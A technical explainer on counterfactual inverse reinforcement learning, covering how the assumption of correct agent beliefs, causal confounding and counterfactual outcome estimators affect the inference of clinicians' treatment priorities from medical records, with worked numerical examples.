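# Counterfactual inverse reinforcement learning and the assumption that the agent's beliefs are correct

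## Inferring goals from decisions, and why beliefs matter

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning in which an analyst observes the decisions of an agent, which can be a person, an animal or a machine, and infers the goal behind them. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that biologists use IRL to study animal behaviour, and engineers use it for tasks that people can demonstrate but struggle to specify. Economists use a closely related method called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both methods in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of is an IRL system that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips.

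Counterfactual IRL is a version of IRL for settings such as hospitals, where the analyst has records but cannot experiment. Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* as a way to explain how doctors choose treatments. The analyst estimates what each available treatment would have done to the patient, then looks for the weights on those outcomes, such as tumour size and side effects, that best account for the doctor's choices. The analyst is estimating the treatments' actual effects, but the doctor chooses according to the effects he or she expects, so the weights describe the doctor's priorities only to the extent that the two agree.

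### States, actions, rewards and dynamics

The usual framework is the Markov decision process, a model of an agent that makes one decision after another. For a driver crossing a town, the state, $s$, is where the car is and how heavy the traffic is at a given moment. The action, $a$, is what the driver does there, such as turning left. The dynamics, $P(s' \mid s, a)$, are the probabilities of each next state, $s'$, given the present state and action. The reward, $R(s,a)$, is a number for how good the agent considers it to take that action in that state. A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state, so it fully describes the agent's behaviour.

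The discount factor, $\gamma$, lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that come later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps away counts for 8.1 now. An agent in this framework tries to maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards, and the value of a state under a policy is that sum, starting from there:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right].$$

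The value of a single action follows from this. It is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s').$$

A perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest $Q$ in every state. People make mistakes, so many analysts assume a noisy version of this rule, in which the probability of an action is proportional to $\exp(\beta Q(s,a))$. Better actions are then more likely, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes.

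"Markov" means that the present state contains all past information relevant to the future. This rarely holds in medicine, because a doctor looks at how a patient has been changing as well as the latest readings. Bica and colleagues therefore replace the state with the history $h$, which contains every observation and action so far.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Reinforcement learning finds a good policy for a given reward function. In 2000, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* addressed the reverse problem of finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given its observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. Ng and Russell also recognised that the solution is not unique, which they called degeneracy.

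*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons why different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the optimal behaviour. And the same policy can be optimal under two quite different goals.

A less obvious source matters more for what follows. Pick any function $b$ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

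$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s') - b(s).$$

Under $R'$, the agent receives a bonus on arriving in a state and loses it on leaving. Over a whole trajectory these terms cancel, apart from the one for the starting state, which no choice can affect. So $R$ and $R'$ produce the same behaviour, and observing the agent in that environment cannot distinguish them. But the formula contains $P$, so the cancellation works for one set of dynamics, and Rawat and Rust stress that under different dynamics the two rewards can lead to different behaviour. An analyst who has picked the wrong reward from this family may predict behaviour perfectly in the original environment and then make wrong predictions when the environment changes.

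A good fit to observed behaviour is weak evidence that an inferred reward is the right one. In an extreme case, an analyst using the noisy-choice model that economists favour can set the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. This "reward" fits the behaviour exactly, but it is useless as an account of what the agent wants because it only restates the action frequencies on a logarithmic scale.

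Researchers have found ways to narrow the set of rewards that could explain an agent's behavior. Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the observed policy performs much better than the alternatives. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that, for agents with a certain kind of noise in their choices, observing the same agent under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. Both approaches take the dynamics as given and address only ambiguity about the reward.

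### The driver on the slower road

Suppose road A takes 30 minutes, road B takes 40, and a driver takes B.

The driver may want only to arrive quickly and wrongly think that B takes 20 minutes, or may know both times and value the view along B at more than 10 minutes of travel. The observed choice is the same in both cases.

In symbols, let $\tilde t_A$ and $\tilde t_B$ be the times the driver believes in, and let $v$ be the number of minutes the driver would give up for the view. The driver takes B when

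$$v > \tilde t_B - \tilde t_A.$$

That single inequality has a desire on the left and beliefs on the right. An analyst who puts in the true times gets $v > 10$ and concludes that the driver loves scenery. With the hurried driver's actual beliefs, the condition is $v > -10$, which someone with no interest in scenery satisfies. Watching the same driver take B every day for a month adds no information if the driver's beliefs stay the same. A sign at the junction showing both travel times would help, because the hurried driver would switch to A and the driver who likes the view would keep taking B.

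Economists have long known about this problem. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) traces the effort to identify beliefs from choices back to Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage, and gives the example of a sick man's wife and how likely she thinks he is to recover. We could offer her bets to find out. If she values a dollar payable if he recovers four times as much as a dollar payable if he does not, she may think recovery is 80% likely and find money equally useful either way. Or she may think it is 50% likely and find money four times as useful if he is well enough to enjoy it with her. She would accept the same bets in either case.

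*Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) explains that this holds generally. For any belief strictly between 0 and 1, some utility function yields exactly the same choices. Multiplying the utility of each outcome by its old probability and dividing by the new one gives this function, because choices depend only on the product of probability and utility, which stays the same. Economists often resolve the ambiguity by assuming that money is worth the same whatever happens, which fixes the desires and lets them solve for the beliefs. IRL usually fixes the beliefs instead and solves for the desires.

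### The correct-beliefs assumption

Keep $P$ for the true dynamics and write $\tilde P$ for the subjective dynamics, the ones the agent believes in. The agent plans with $\tilde P$, choosing the action that maximises

$$R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde V(s'),$$

where $\tilde V$ is the value the agent expects. Then the world produces the next state according to $P$. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk--Nash Equilibria* (2026) calls the agent's version of the problem a subjective Markov decision process: same states, actions, rewards and discount factor, different dynamics.

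The correct-beliefs assumption is that the two sets of dynamics coincide:

$$\tilde P(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s,a) \quad \text{for all } s, a, s'.$$

In practice the analyst usually has only an estimate $\hat P$ from data, so the working assumption becomes $\tilde P = \hat P$. This requires the agent's beliefs to contain the same errors as the analyst's estimate.

Classic IRL assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct because of how it infers the reward. The analyst proposes a reward, works out what an agent with that reward would do, compares the result with the observed behaviour, adjusts the reward and repeats. Working out what the agent would do means solving its planning problem, which requires dynamics. The analyst uses the dynamics already available, from a simulator or a table of transition probabilities.

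The dependence is plain in Ng and Russell's original condition, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives in a few lines for a lecture course. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and the agent takes action $a_1$. Since the immediate reward is the same for every action, it drops out of the comparison, and $a_1$ is optimal exactly when

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a_1)\, V^{\pi}(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^{\pi}(s') \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

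The analyst learns about the reward only from inequalities of this kind, one for each state and rejected action. Their coefficients are the transition probabilities, so if the agent based its decisions on different probabilities from the ones the analyst uses, the analyst is solving the wrong inequalities.

Economists call the same assumption rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong identifying assumption. It removes most of the unknowns. With 10 states and 3 actions, their formula gives 321 unknowns: 300 transition probabilities, 20 rewards (once the analyst has fixed one reward in each state by convention) and the discount factor. A complete description of the agent's behaviour contains only 20 free numbers. If the analyst assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct and that the discount factor is known, only the 20 rewards remain, as many unknowns as there are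 free numbers in the behaviour.

Another substantive argument for the assumption is that experience corrects mistakes. Somebody who drives road B every day will find out that it takes 40 minutes. This argument is reasonable for actions the agent takes often and whose results are easy to see, but much less so for actions the agent avoids. A hurried driver who wrongly believes that road A takes 50 minutes will stay on B and never discover the mistake.

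The analyst also cannot check the assumption by watching what happens after each decision. The true dynamics generate the transitions, so the transitions do not show what the agent expected. The same difficulty arises in *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), which studies someone who offers contracts to an agent with a mistaken model. Direct evidence of expectations has to come from another source. *Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (2020) treats the assumption as a hypothesis to test, $\psi = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathcal{I}]$, where $\psi$ is the outcome a person says they expect, $Y$ is the actual outcome and $\mathcal{I}$ is the information the person has. The test needs survey answers about expectations, which a log of decisions does not contain.

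Skalse and Abate find that even a mild error in the dynamics $\tilde P$ or the discount factor can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. In an earlier summary, *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), they report that none of the three standard models of behaviour (perfect optimality and two forms of noisy optimality) is robust to wrong dynamics. These theorems show that roughly correct beliefs do not guarantee a roughly correct reward, but they describe what can happen with unlimited data and do not measure how far off a typical study of real people would be.

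The purpose of inferring a reward also matters. An engineer who wants a robot to imitate a demonstrator may not care whether the inferred reward is the demonstrator's true one, as long as the robot performs well, but an auditor who wants to know what a doctor cares about needs the doctor's true reward.

### What would have happened under another treatment

Bica and colleagues note that classic IRL algorithms need either full knowledge of the dynamics $P$ or the freedom to interact with the environment. In a hospital, the analyst doesn't start out knowing $P$ and can't try out treatments on patients to see what a candidate policy would do. The analyst therefore has to estimate the effects of treatments from past records, which is a problem in causal inference.

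Statisticians define the effect of a treatment using potential outcomes. For each patient and each action $a$, let $Y[a]$ be the outcome that would follow if the doctor took that action. With a drug, $Y[1]$ is what happens to the patient on the drug and $Y[0]$ is what happens to the same patient without it. The treatment effect is the difference, $Y[1] - Y[0]$. Only one of the two outcomes occurs, so the analyst can never observe the effect in a single patient and must compare different patients. These comparisons can go wrong because doctors do not assign treatments at random.

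Take an invented example. A drug reduces complications, and doctors give it mostly to the patients who are most ill.

| Patients | On the drug | Complications | Not on the drug | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (100) | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| Mild (100) | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| All (200) | 100 | 42 (42%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |

The drug cuts complications by 20 percentage points among severe patients and by 10 among mild patients. But the bottom row has more complications with the drug than without it, so an analyst who looked only at that row would call the drug harmful. This distortion is called confounding, and it occurs because severity influences both the treatment and the outcome. Comparing patients only with others of the same severity removes it. The problem gets harder over a long illness, because today's severity depends partly on last week's treatment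 and influences tomorrow's treatment.

Bica and colleagues rely on three standard assumptions to recover potential outcomes from records. Let $A_t$ be the action at time $t$, $X_{t+1}$ the observation that follows, and $h_t$ the history so far.

- Consistency: the outcome in the record is the potential outcome of the action in the record. If the doctor takes action $a$ at time $t$, then $X_{t+1} = Y_{t+1}[a]$. It fails if "on the drug" covers two very different doses.
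- Overlap: every action has some chance of being chosen in every history, $\Pr(A_t = a \mid h_t) > 0$ for all $a$. If doctors always give antibiotics to patients with a certain set of symptoms, the records contain nobody from whom to learn what happens without them.
- No hidden confounders: among patients with the same recorded history, the choice of action carries no further information about the potential outcomes, $\{Y_{t+1}[a]\}_{a} \perp A_t \mid h_t$. It fails if the doctor reacts to a patient's grey complexion and nobody writes the complexion down.

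Together they turn a question about what would have happened into one about what did:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{t+1}[a] \mid h_t] = \mathbb{E}[Y_{t+1}[a] \mid A_t = a, h_t] = \mathbb{E}[X_{t+1} \mid A_t = a, h_t].$$

The first step uses the absence of hidden confounders, the second uses consistency, and overlap guarantees that there are patients to average over. The last expression contains only recorded quantities, so the analyst can estimate it. Overlap is a slightly awkward assumption for IRL, because a doctor who always chose the single best treatment would violate it. The analyst therefore needs an expert whose choices vary.

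None of the three assumptions mentions what the doctor believes. They connect the records to the world, and they can all hold while the doctor is badly mistaken. Indeed a doctor who had learned from the ward by crude comparison, with something like the bottom row of the table in mind, would think the drug harmful, while the analyst who adjusted for severity would know better. Counterfactual IRL defines the reward in terms of $\mathbb{E}[Y_{t+1}[a] \mid h_t]$, so for that method the correct-beliefs assumption takes the form

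$$\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[Y_{t+1}[a] \mid h_t] = \mathbb{E}[Y_{t+1}[a] \mid h_t] \quad \text{for all } a \text{ and } h_t,$$

with the doctor's expectation on the left and the true one, or in practice the analyst's estimate of it, on the right. Better causal inference improves the right-hand side and leaves the left where it was.

An observer of decisions must therefore account for the reward $R$, the true dynamics $P$ and the subjective dynamics $\tilde P$. Methods differ in which of these the observer knows, infers or can only bound. Classic IRL takes $P$ as known, sets $\tilde P$ equal to it and infers $R$. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis in which the reward is known, since servers plainly want to win the game, so the researchers can infer what servers believe about where to aim. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats the agent's beliefs about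 the world as uncertain and examines which actions remain possible.

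## How counterfactual inverse reinforcement learning works

In classic IRL, the analyst can test each guess at the reward by running the policy it implies, which is impossible in a hospital. There, the analyst has only a fixed set of records, with a sequence of readings and treatments $(x_0, a_0, x_1, a_1, \dots, x_T)$ for each patient. Machine-learning researchers call this the batch setting. The doctor's decisions also depend on each patient's whole history.

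Bica and colleagues (ICLR 2021) handle both difficulties with a model that uses a patient's history to predict the patient's next readings under any treatment. The predictions define the reward and substitute for the experiments that the analyst can't do.

The paper abbreviates the method as CIRL. Many researchers use the same letters for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a different idea in which a person and a robot both work towards the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is.

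### A reward made of predicted outcomes

The reward for taking action $a$ after history $h$ is a weighted sum of the outcomes that the action would cause:

$$R(h, a) = w \cdot \mathbb{E}[Y_{t+1}[a] \mid h].$$

In the example that Bica and colleagues use, a doctor decides whether to treat a cancer patient. Write $\hat U(a)$ for the tumour volume that the model predicts after action $a$, and $\hat Z(a)$ for the predicted side effects. The reward is then

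$$R(h, a) = w_u\, \hat U(a) + w_z\, \hat Z(a).$$

A doctor who wants a small tumour and few side effects has two negative weights, $w_u$ for the tumour and $w_z$ for the side effects. If $|w_u| > |w_z|$, the doctor cares more about shrinking the tumour than about avoiding side effects, and so treats aggressively.

In an invented example, the tumour and side effects are each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Treatment would leave the patient with a tumour of 0.4 and side effects of 0.5, while waiting would leave 0.6 and 0.2. With weights of $-0.7$ on the tumour and $-0.3$ on side effects, treating scores $-0.43$ and waiting scores $-0.48$, so the doctor treats. With the weights swapped, treating scores $-0.47$ and waiting scores $-0.32$, so the doctor waits. A doctor who considers only the next step treats when $0.2\,|w_u| > 0.3\,|w_z|$, that is, when the tumour matters more than 1.5 times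 as much as side effects.

The outcomes need a common scale because the size of a weight depends on the units of its outcome. If an analyst switched from cubic centimetres to cubic millimetres, the weight on tumour volume would shrink a thousandfold, though nothing about the doctor had changed. The sizes of two weights can be compared only when both outcomes have comparable units, and the comparison still depends on the range the analyst chose for each outcome.

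Earlier batch methods also used weighted sums, but they often weighted the internal activations of a neural network, so an auditor could not tell what a large weight meant. Counterfactual inverse reinforcement learning weights predicted outcomes such as temperature, so a doctor could understand a large weight and dispute it.

### When past treatment changes later patients

The remaining steps depend on estimating $\mathbb{E}[Y_{t+1}[a] \mid h_t]$ well. Under the three standard assumptions, an analyst with unlimited data could do this by regressing the next reading on the treatment and the full history. With a few thousand patients, this regression is least reliable for treatments that doctors rarely chose, because its predictions there depend on a few cases and on the model's assumed form. IRL needs those predictions because many of the policies it tries choose these rare treatments.

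Looking two or more steps ahead is harder, and more data does not help. In the earlier invented example, doctors give a drug mostly to the most ill patients, and it cuts complications from 70% to 50% among severe patients and from 20% to 10% among mild ones. In a two-week version of the example, these figures apply to the second week. All 200 patients took the drug in the first week, after which 100 were severe and 100 mild. Doctors then gave the drug to 80 of the severe patients and 20 of the mild ones.

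At the start of the first week, an analyst wants to compare giving the drug in both weeks with giving it in the first week only. Nobody knows yet which patients will be severe in the second week, so the correct estimate for each plan averages over both possibilities. Giving the drug in both weeks leads to complications in $0.5 \times 50\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 30\%$ of patients, and giving it in the first week only leads to complications in $0.5 \times 70\% + 0.5 \times 20\% = 45\%$.

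A regression of the final outcome on the starting history and the two treatments gives 42% and 30% instead. It compares the patients who received each plan, and most of those who got the drug twice were severely ill. An analyst who relied on this regression would stop a useful drug after a week.

Adding second-week severity to the regression corrects this comparison but hides the benefit of the first dose. Suppose that 80% of patients would have become severe without the first dose, and that the first dose affects complications only by changing severity. Then, for patients who take the drug in the second week, skipping the first dose raises the complication rate from 30% to 42%. But the first dose makes no difference among patients of equal severity, so a regression that holds severity fixed estimates its effect as zero.

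*From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) calls this treatment-confounder feedback: past treatments change a patient's condition, and the condition then affects both the next treatment and the outcome. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2024), in *IGC-Net for conditional average potential outcome estimation over time*, write the error as an inequality. For a plan of $\tau \ge 2$ steps, in general

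$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{t+\tau}[a_{t:t+\tau-1}] \mid h_t] \neq \mathbb{E}[Y_{t+\tau} \mid h_t, A_{t:t+\tau-1} = a_{t:t+\tau-1}].$$

The averaging that gave 30% and 45% is a two-step case of G-computation, which the epidemiologist James Robins introduced in 1986. The analyst predicts the patient's condition after the first treatment, predicts the outcome of the second treatment from each possible condition, and weights the results by how likely each condition is:

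$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{t+2}[a, a'] \mid h] = \sum_{x} \Pr(X_{t+1} = x \mid h, a)\; \mathbb{E}[Y_{t+2} \mid h, a, x, a'].$$

### Inverse probability weighting

Inverse probability weighting is another way to get the right answer. The analyst estimates how likely each patient was to receive the treatment they received, and weights the patient by the inverse of that probability. The weighted data then look as if doctors had assigned treatment at random. In the example, a severe patient had an 80% chance of getting the drug in the second week, so each of the 80 who got it counts as 1.25 patients. A mild patient had a 20% chance, so each of the 20 who got it counts as 5. The weighted group contains 100 severe and 100 mild patients, with 50 and 10 complications, which gives $60/200 = 30\%$. The same calculation for patients off the drug gives 45%.

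Weighting can make the estimate unstable because a few patients can have a large effect on it. Only two mild patients on the drug had complications, and one more would have moved the estimate by 2.5 percentage points. Over a longer plan the weights multiply, so a patient who received a treatment with a 20% probability five times in a row counts as 3,125 patients. In *Estimating Counterfactual Treatment Outcomes over Time Through Adversarially Balanced Representations*, Bica, Jordon and colleagues (2020) cite this instability and the damage done by a wrong model of the treatment probabilities as reasons to look for an alternative.

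### Balanced representations

Their alternative is the Counterfactual Recurrent Network, which supplies the predictions for counterfactual IRL. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, reads the patient's history and compresses it into a list of numbers, $\Phi(h_t)$. A second network predicts the next outcome from $\Phi(h_t)$ and the treatment. A third tries to guess from $\Phi(h_t)$ alone which treatment the doctor gave. Training adjusts the summary to reduce

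$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{outcome}} - \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{treatment}},$$

where each term measures a network's prediction error. The minus sign means that the summary improves when the guesser does worse, while the guesser itself trains to do better. $\lambda$ sets how much this contest counts relative to accurate outcome predictions. At the optimum of the contest, the summaries have the same distribution whichever treatment the patient received:

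$$P(\Phi(h_t) \mid A_t = 1) = \dots = P(\Phi(h_t) \mid A_t = K).$$

In a simulation of lung cancer, when treatment depended most strongly on the patient's history, the network's one-step predictions of the outcomes of untried treatments had 48.1% less error than those of the same architecture with $\lambda = 0$. The difference was small when treatment did not depend on history.

But balancing is a risky substitute for weighting because it can remove information needed to predict outcomes. In the drug example, suppose the history records only whether the patient is severe. Severity predicts treatment, so a perfectly balanced summary cannot contain it. The outcome network then has only the treatment as input, and its best predictions are 42% with the drug and 30% without it, the confounded figures that balancing was meant to remove. In practice, $\lambda$ limits this loss of information, because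 a summary that drops severity predicts outcomes badly. Weighting, by contrast, changes only how much each patient counts and leaves the patient's description intact.

Later papers raise versions of this objection. *Bayesian Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2023) argues that balanced representations have guarantees only for one-off treatments and do not remove bias from confounders that change over time. Hess and colleagues make the stronger claim that when the network predicts several steps ahead, it estimates the right-hand side of their inequality, so no amount of data removes the error.

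### The estimators that came after

By 2025, the Counterfactual Recurrent Network had become a baseline for newer methods. *Causal Transformer for Estimating Counterfactual Outcomes* (2022) kept the idea of balancing but replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. G-Net (2021) and G-transformer (2024) use G-computation and simulate the patient's condition at every step. Hess and colleagues' IGC-Net also uses G-computation, but replaces the simulation with a chain of regressions that works backwards from the final outcome. Their comparison includes recurrent marginal structural networks, a neural version of inverse probability weighting. The errors below are averages over five runs, and lower is better. The two columns use different scales.

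| Estimator | Correction | Tumour simulation, 2 steps ahead, strongest confounding | Simulated outcomes from real intensive-care readings, 6 steps ahead, 1,000 training samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Recurrent Network | Balancing | 4.80 | 0.95 |
| Causal Transformer | Balancing | 4.49 | 0.60 |
| Recurrent marginal structural networks | Weighting | 4.62 | 1.02 |
| G-Net | G-computation by simulation | 4.24 | 1.03 |
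| G-transformer | G-computation by simulation | 6.00 | 0.97 |
| IGC-Net | G-computation by regression | 3.71 | 0.54 |

IGC-Net does best in both columns, though its own designers ran the test. The other results fit the theory less well. On the intensive-care data, the old network slightly outperforms three methods that target the right quantity, and the Causal Transformer clearly outperforms them. Hess and colleagues attribute this to the 25 vital signs in the data, which make weights unstable and simulations inaccurate. With a thousand samples, a biased estimator can be more accurate than an unbiased one if its estimates vary less.

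*DeepBlip* (Ma, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2025) estimates how much each treatment in a plan adds to the final outcome and sums the contributions. *Causal Longitudinal Prior-Fitted Networks for Counterfactual Outcome Prediction* (Zare, Zare and colleagues, 2026) trains one model on about 2.6 million synthetic prediction tasks, then applies it to new patient groups without retraining. *CAETC* (Nguyen, Robles-Granda and Varshney, 2026) still uses balancing through a contest between networks, but also trains the summary to reproduce the patient's current readings so that balancing cannot erase them.

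The estimator in counterfactual IRL can be replaced, so an analyst today could choose a newer one, but the choice is less obvious than it looks from the table. The reward needs predictions only one step ahead, and at one step IGC-Net reduces to an ordinary regression on the history. The objection about predictions several steps ahead therefore does not directly affect the reward, but the objection that balancing discards information does. IRL also has to evaluate policies that react to each new reading, whereas IGC-Net and DeepBlip are built to predict the result of a fixed plan. G-Net fits this need better, despite its middling scores, because it simulates those readings.

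### Comparing policies by the outcomes they accumulate

Write $\phi(h,a) = \mathbb{E}[Y_{t+1}[a] \mid h]$ for the predicted outcomes, which serve as the features of the reward. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of these features that the policy is expected to collect:

$$\mu^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(H_t, A_t) \;\middle|\; \pi\right].$$

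With two outcomes, $\mu^\pi$ is a pair of numbers, such as total tumour volume and total side effects. The expected value of a policy is $w \cdot \mu^{\pi}$. Abbeel and Ng built a method on this fact in 2004. If a policy has nearly the same feature expectations as the expert, it earns nearly the same reward whatever the expert's weights are, so the analyst can look for such a policy before knowing the weights. If the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1 and the two sets of feature expectations are a distance of $\epsilon$ apart, the values differ by at most $\epsilon$.

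Researchers call this max-margin IRL because the analyst looks for the weights under which the expert outperforms the policies tried so far by the largest margin. In each round, the analyst finds the best policy for those weights and adds it to the policies the expert is compared against.

The expert's own feature expectations come straight from the records of $N$ patients:

$$\mu^{\pi_E} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(\phi^i_0 + \gamma\, \phi^i_1 + \gamma^2 \phi^i_2 + \dots\right),$$

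where $\phi^i_t$ stands for the predicted outcomes of the treatment that patient $i$ received at time $t$.

For any other policy the records are of the wrong kind, since they show what followed the doctor's choices. Bica and colleagues fill the gap with a procedure they call counterfactual $\mu$-learning. It estimates $\mu^\pi(h,a)$, the feature expectations from history $h$ onwards if the first action is $a$ and the policy chooses every later one. Take any recorded history and any action, including one the doctor did not choose. The model predicts the next readings, and appending them to the history gives

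$$h' = (h, a, \mathbb{E}[Y[a] \mid h]).$$

The target for the estimate is the features collected now plus the discounted features expected from $h'$:

$$y = \phi(h,a) + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid h')\, \hat\mu^{\pi}(h',a').$$

The estimate then moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the target:

$$\hat\mu^{\pi}(h,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\, \hat\mu^{\pi}(h,a) + \alpha\, y.$$

Suppose the current estimate is $(2.0, 3.0)$, the predicted features are $(0.4, 0.5)$ and the estimate at $h'$ is $(2.2, 3.1)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the target is $(2.38, 3.29)$, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate moves to $(2.038, 3.029)$. A recurrent network stores the estimates because there are too many histories for a table, and training repeats this update 20,000 times on batches of 256 histories. Averaging the estimates over the patients' starting histories and the policy's first actions gives $\hat\mu^\pi$.

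Finding the best policy for the current weights uses almost the same update. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, replaces the features with the reward and assumes the best next action instead of the policy's:

$$Q(h,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\, Q(h,a) + \alpha\Big(w \cdot \phi(h,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(h',a')\Big).$$

The new policy takes the action with the highest $Q$ after each history.

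### The projection step

The analyst starts with random weights, finds the best policy $\pi_0$ for them and computes its feature expectations. These are the first value of a running point, $\bar\mu_0 = \mu^{\pi_0}$. Round $k$ then sets the weights to the difference between the expert and the running point,

$$w_k = \mu^{\pi_E} - \bar\mu_{k-1},$$

which rewards the outcomes where the expert is higher and penalises those where the expert is lower. Q-learning finds the best policy $\pi_k$ for $w_k$, and $\mu$-learning finds its feature expectations. Finally the running point moves to the place closest to the expert on the line through $\bar\mu_{k-1}$ and $\mu^{\pi_k}$:

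$$\bar\mu_k = \bar\mu_{k-1} + \frac{(\mu^{\pi_k} - \bar\mu_{k-1}) \cdot (\mu^{\pi_E} - \bar\mu_{k-1})}{\|\mu^{\pi_k} - \bar\mu_{k-1}\|^2}\,(\mu^{\pi_k} - \bar\mu_{k-1}).$$

As an example of one step, suppose the expert's totals for tumour volume and side effects are $(3, 3)$ and the starting policy's are $(5, 4)$, which are worse on both counts. The first weights are then $w_1 = (3,3) - (5,4) = (-2, -1)$, so tumour volume counts twice as much as side effects. Suppose the best policy for these weights treats aggressively and has totals of $(1, 6)$.

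The line from $(5,4)$ to $(1,6)$ has direction $(-4, 2)$, and the expert lies at $(-2, -1)$ from its start. The fraction in the formula is

$$\frac{(-4)(-2) + (2)(-1)}{(-4)^2 + 2^2} = \frac{6}{20} = 0.3,$$

so the new running point is $(5,4) + 0.3 \times (-4, 2) = (3.8, 4.6)$. Its distance from the expert is 1.79, down from 2.24. The next weights are $w_2 = (3,3) - (3.8, 4.6) = (-0.8, -1.6)$. The aggressive policy overshot, and side effects now matter twice as much as the tumour.

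The loop stops when the running point is within a threshold $\epsilon$ of the expert or after 50 rounds. Bica and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.001. The loop returns the weights from the round whose policy came closest to the expert, which may not be the last round.

Stopping early can give misleading weights. If the best policy for $w_2$ is a cautious one with totals of $(4, 2)$, it is the closest to the expert of the three policies so far, and stopping here would return $w_2$. But under $w_2$ the cautious policy scores $-6.4$ and the expert $-7.2$, so these weights make the expert's choices a mistake. For the expert to score better than all three policies, the weight on side effects would have to be between two thirds of the weight on the tumour and equal to it. The algorithm checks how close the feature expectations are, and Bica and colleagues rely on experiments, not a proof, for the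 claim that the closest policy's weights resemble the expert's.

An analyst who wants to imitate the expert can also mix the policies. Following the cautious policy for 72% of patients and the aggressive one for 28% gives average totals of $(3.16, 3.12)$, only 0.2 from the expert's. In general, the analyst looks for probabilities $\lambda_i$ that bring $\sum_i \lambda_i \mu^{\pi_i}$ as close as possible to $\mu^{\pi_E}$. Such a mixture may perform as well as the expert, but it explains the expert's behavior poorly because it describes a doctor who picks a set of priorities at random for each patient.

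### Replacing the next reading with its average

The next history $h'$ contains the mean predicted outcome, whereas g-computation averages over the whole range of possible outcomes. The two approaches give the same result when whatever the analyst computes from the next outcome is a linear function of it, because the average of a linear function equals its value at the average. This holds if the disease responds linearly and the next treatment does not depend on that outcome. Using the mean also introduces little error when the outcome is very predictable, because the actual outcome is then close to the mean.

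A policy that reacts to the reading breaks the condition. In the drug example, if half the patients are severe in the second week and the policy treats only severe patients, the true complication rate is $0.5 \times 50\% + 0.5 \times 20\% = 35\%$. The mean replaces these patients with a single half-severe patient, whom the policy must either treat or not. If complications vary in a straight line with severity, the predicted rate is 30% with treatment and 45% without, and both are wrong. The records also contain no half-severe patients, so the network has to extrapolate.

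Using mean outcomes also ignores the value of waiting for information. Suppose a test next week is equally likely to come back positive or negative. Treating is worth $+1$ after a positive result and $-1$ after a negative one, and not treating is worth 0. A doctor who waits for the result can expect 0.5. At the average result, treating and not treating are both worth 0, so Q-learning with mean outcomes assigns no value to waiting. The method may then attribute the doctor's delay to reluctance to treat.

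The loop compares the expert's feature expectations, which come from real histories, with those of each candidate policy, which come from histories built from means. Even the doctor's own policy could therefore have different feature expectations under $\mu$-learning than in the records, and the projection step would adjust the weights to account for a difference caused by using means.

The shortcut is still common. Zare and colleagues' 2026 model predicts a full distribution for the next outcome, but when it forecasts several steps ahead, it feeds only the mean into the next prediction. An estimator that draws many possible next readings, as G-Net does, would let an analyst average $\hat\mu^\pi(h',a')$ over them, but it would take more computation and the distribution would have to be right.

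### Earlier batch methods and the starting policy

Klein, Geist and Pietquin had already adapted IRL to fixed records in 2011. They estimated feature expectations with LSTD-Q, which uses least squares to find a linear function that satisfies the $\mu$ equation as nearly as possible on the recorded transitions. In 2019, Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez replaced the linear function with a neural network and called the result deep successor features. Both methods rely on the Markov assumption.

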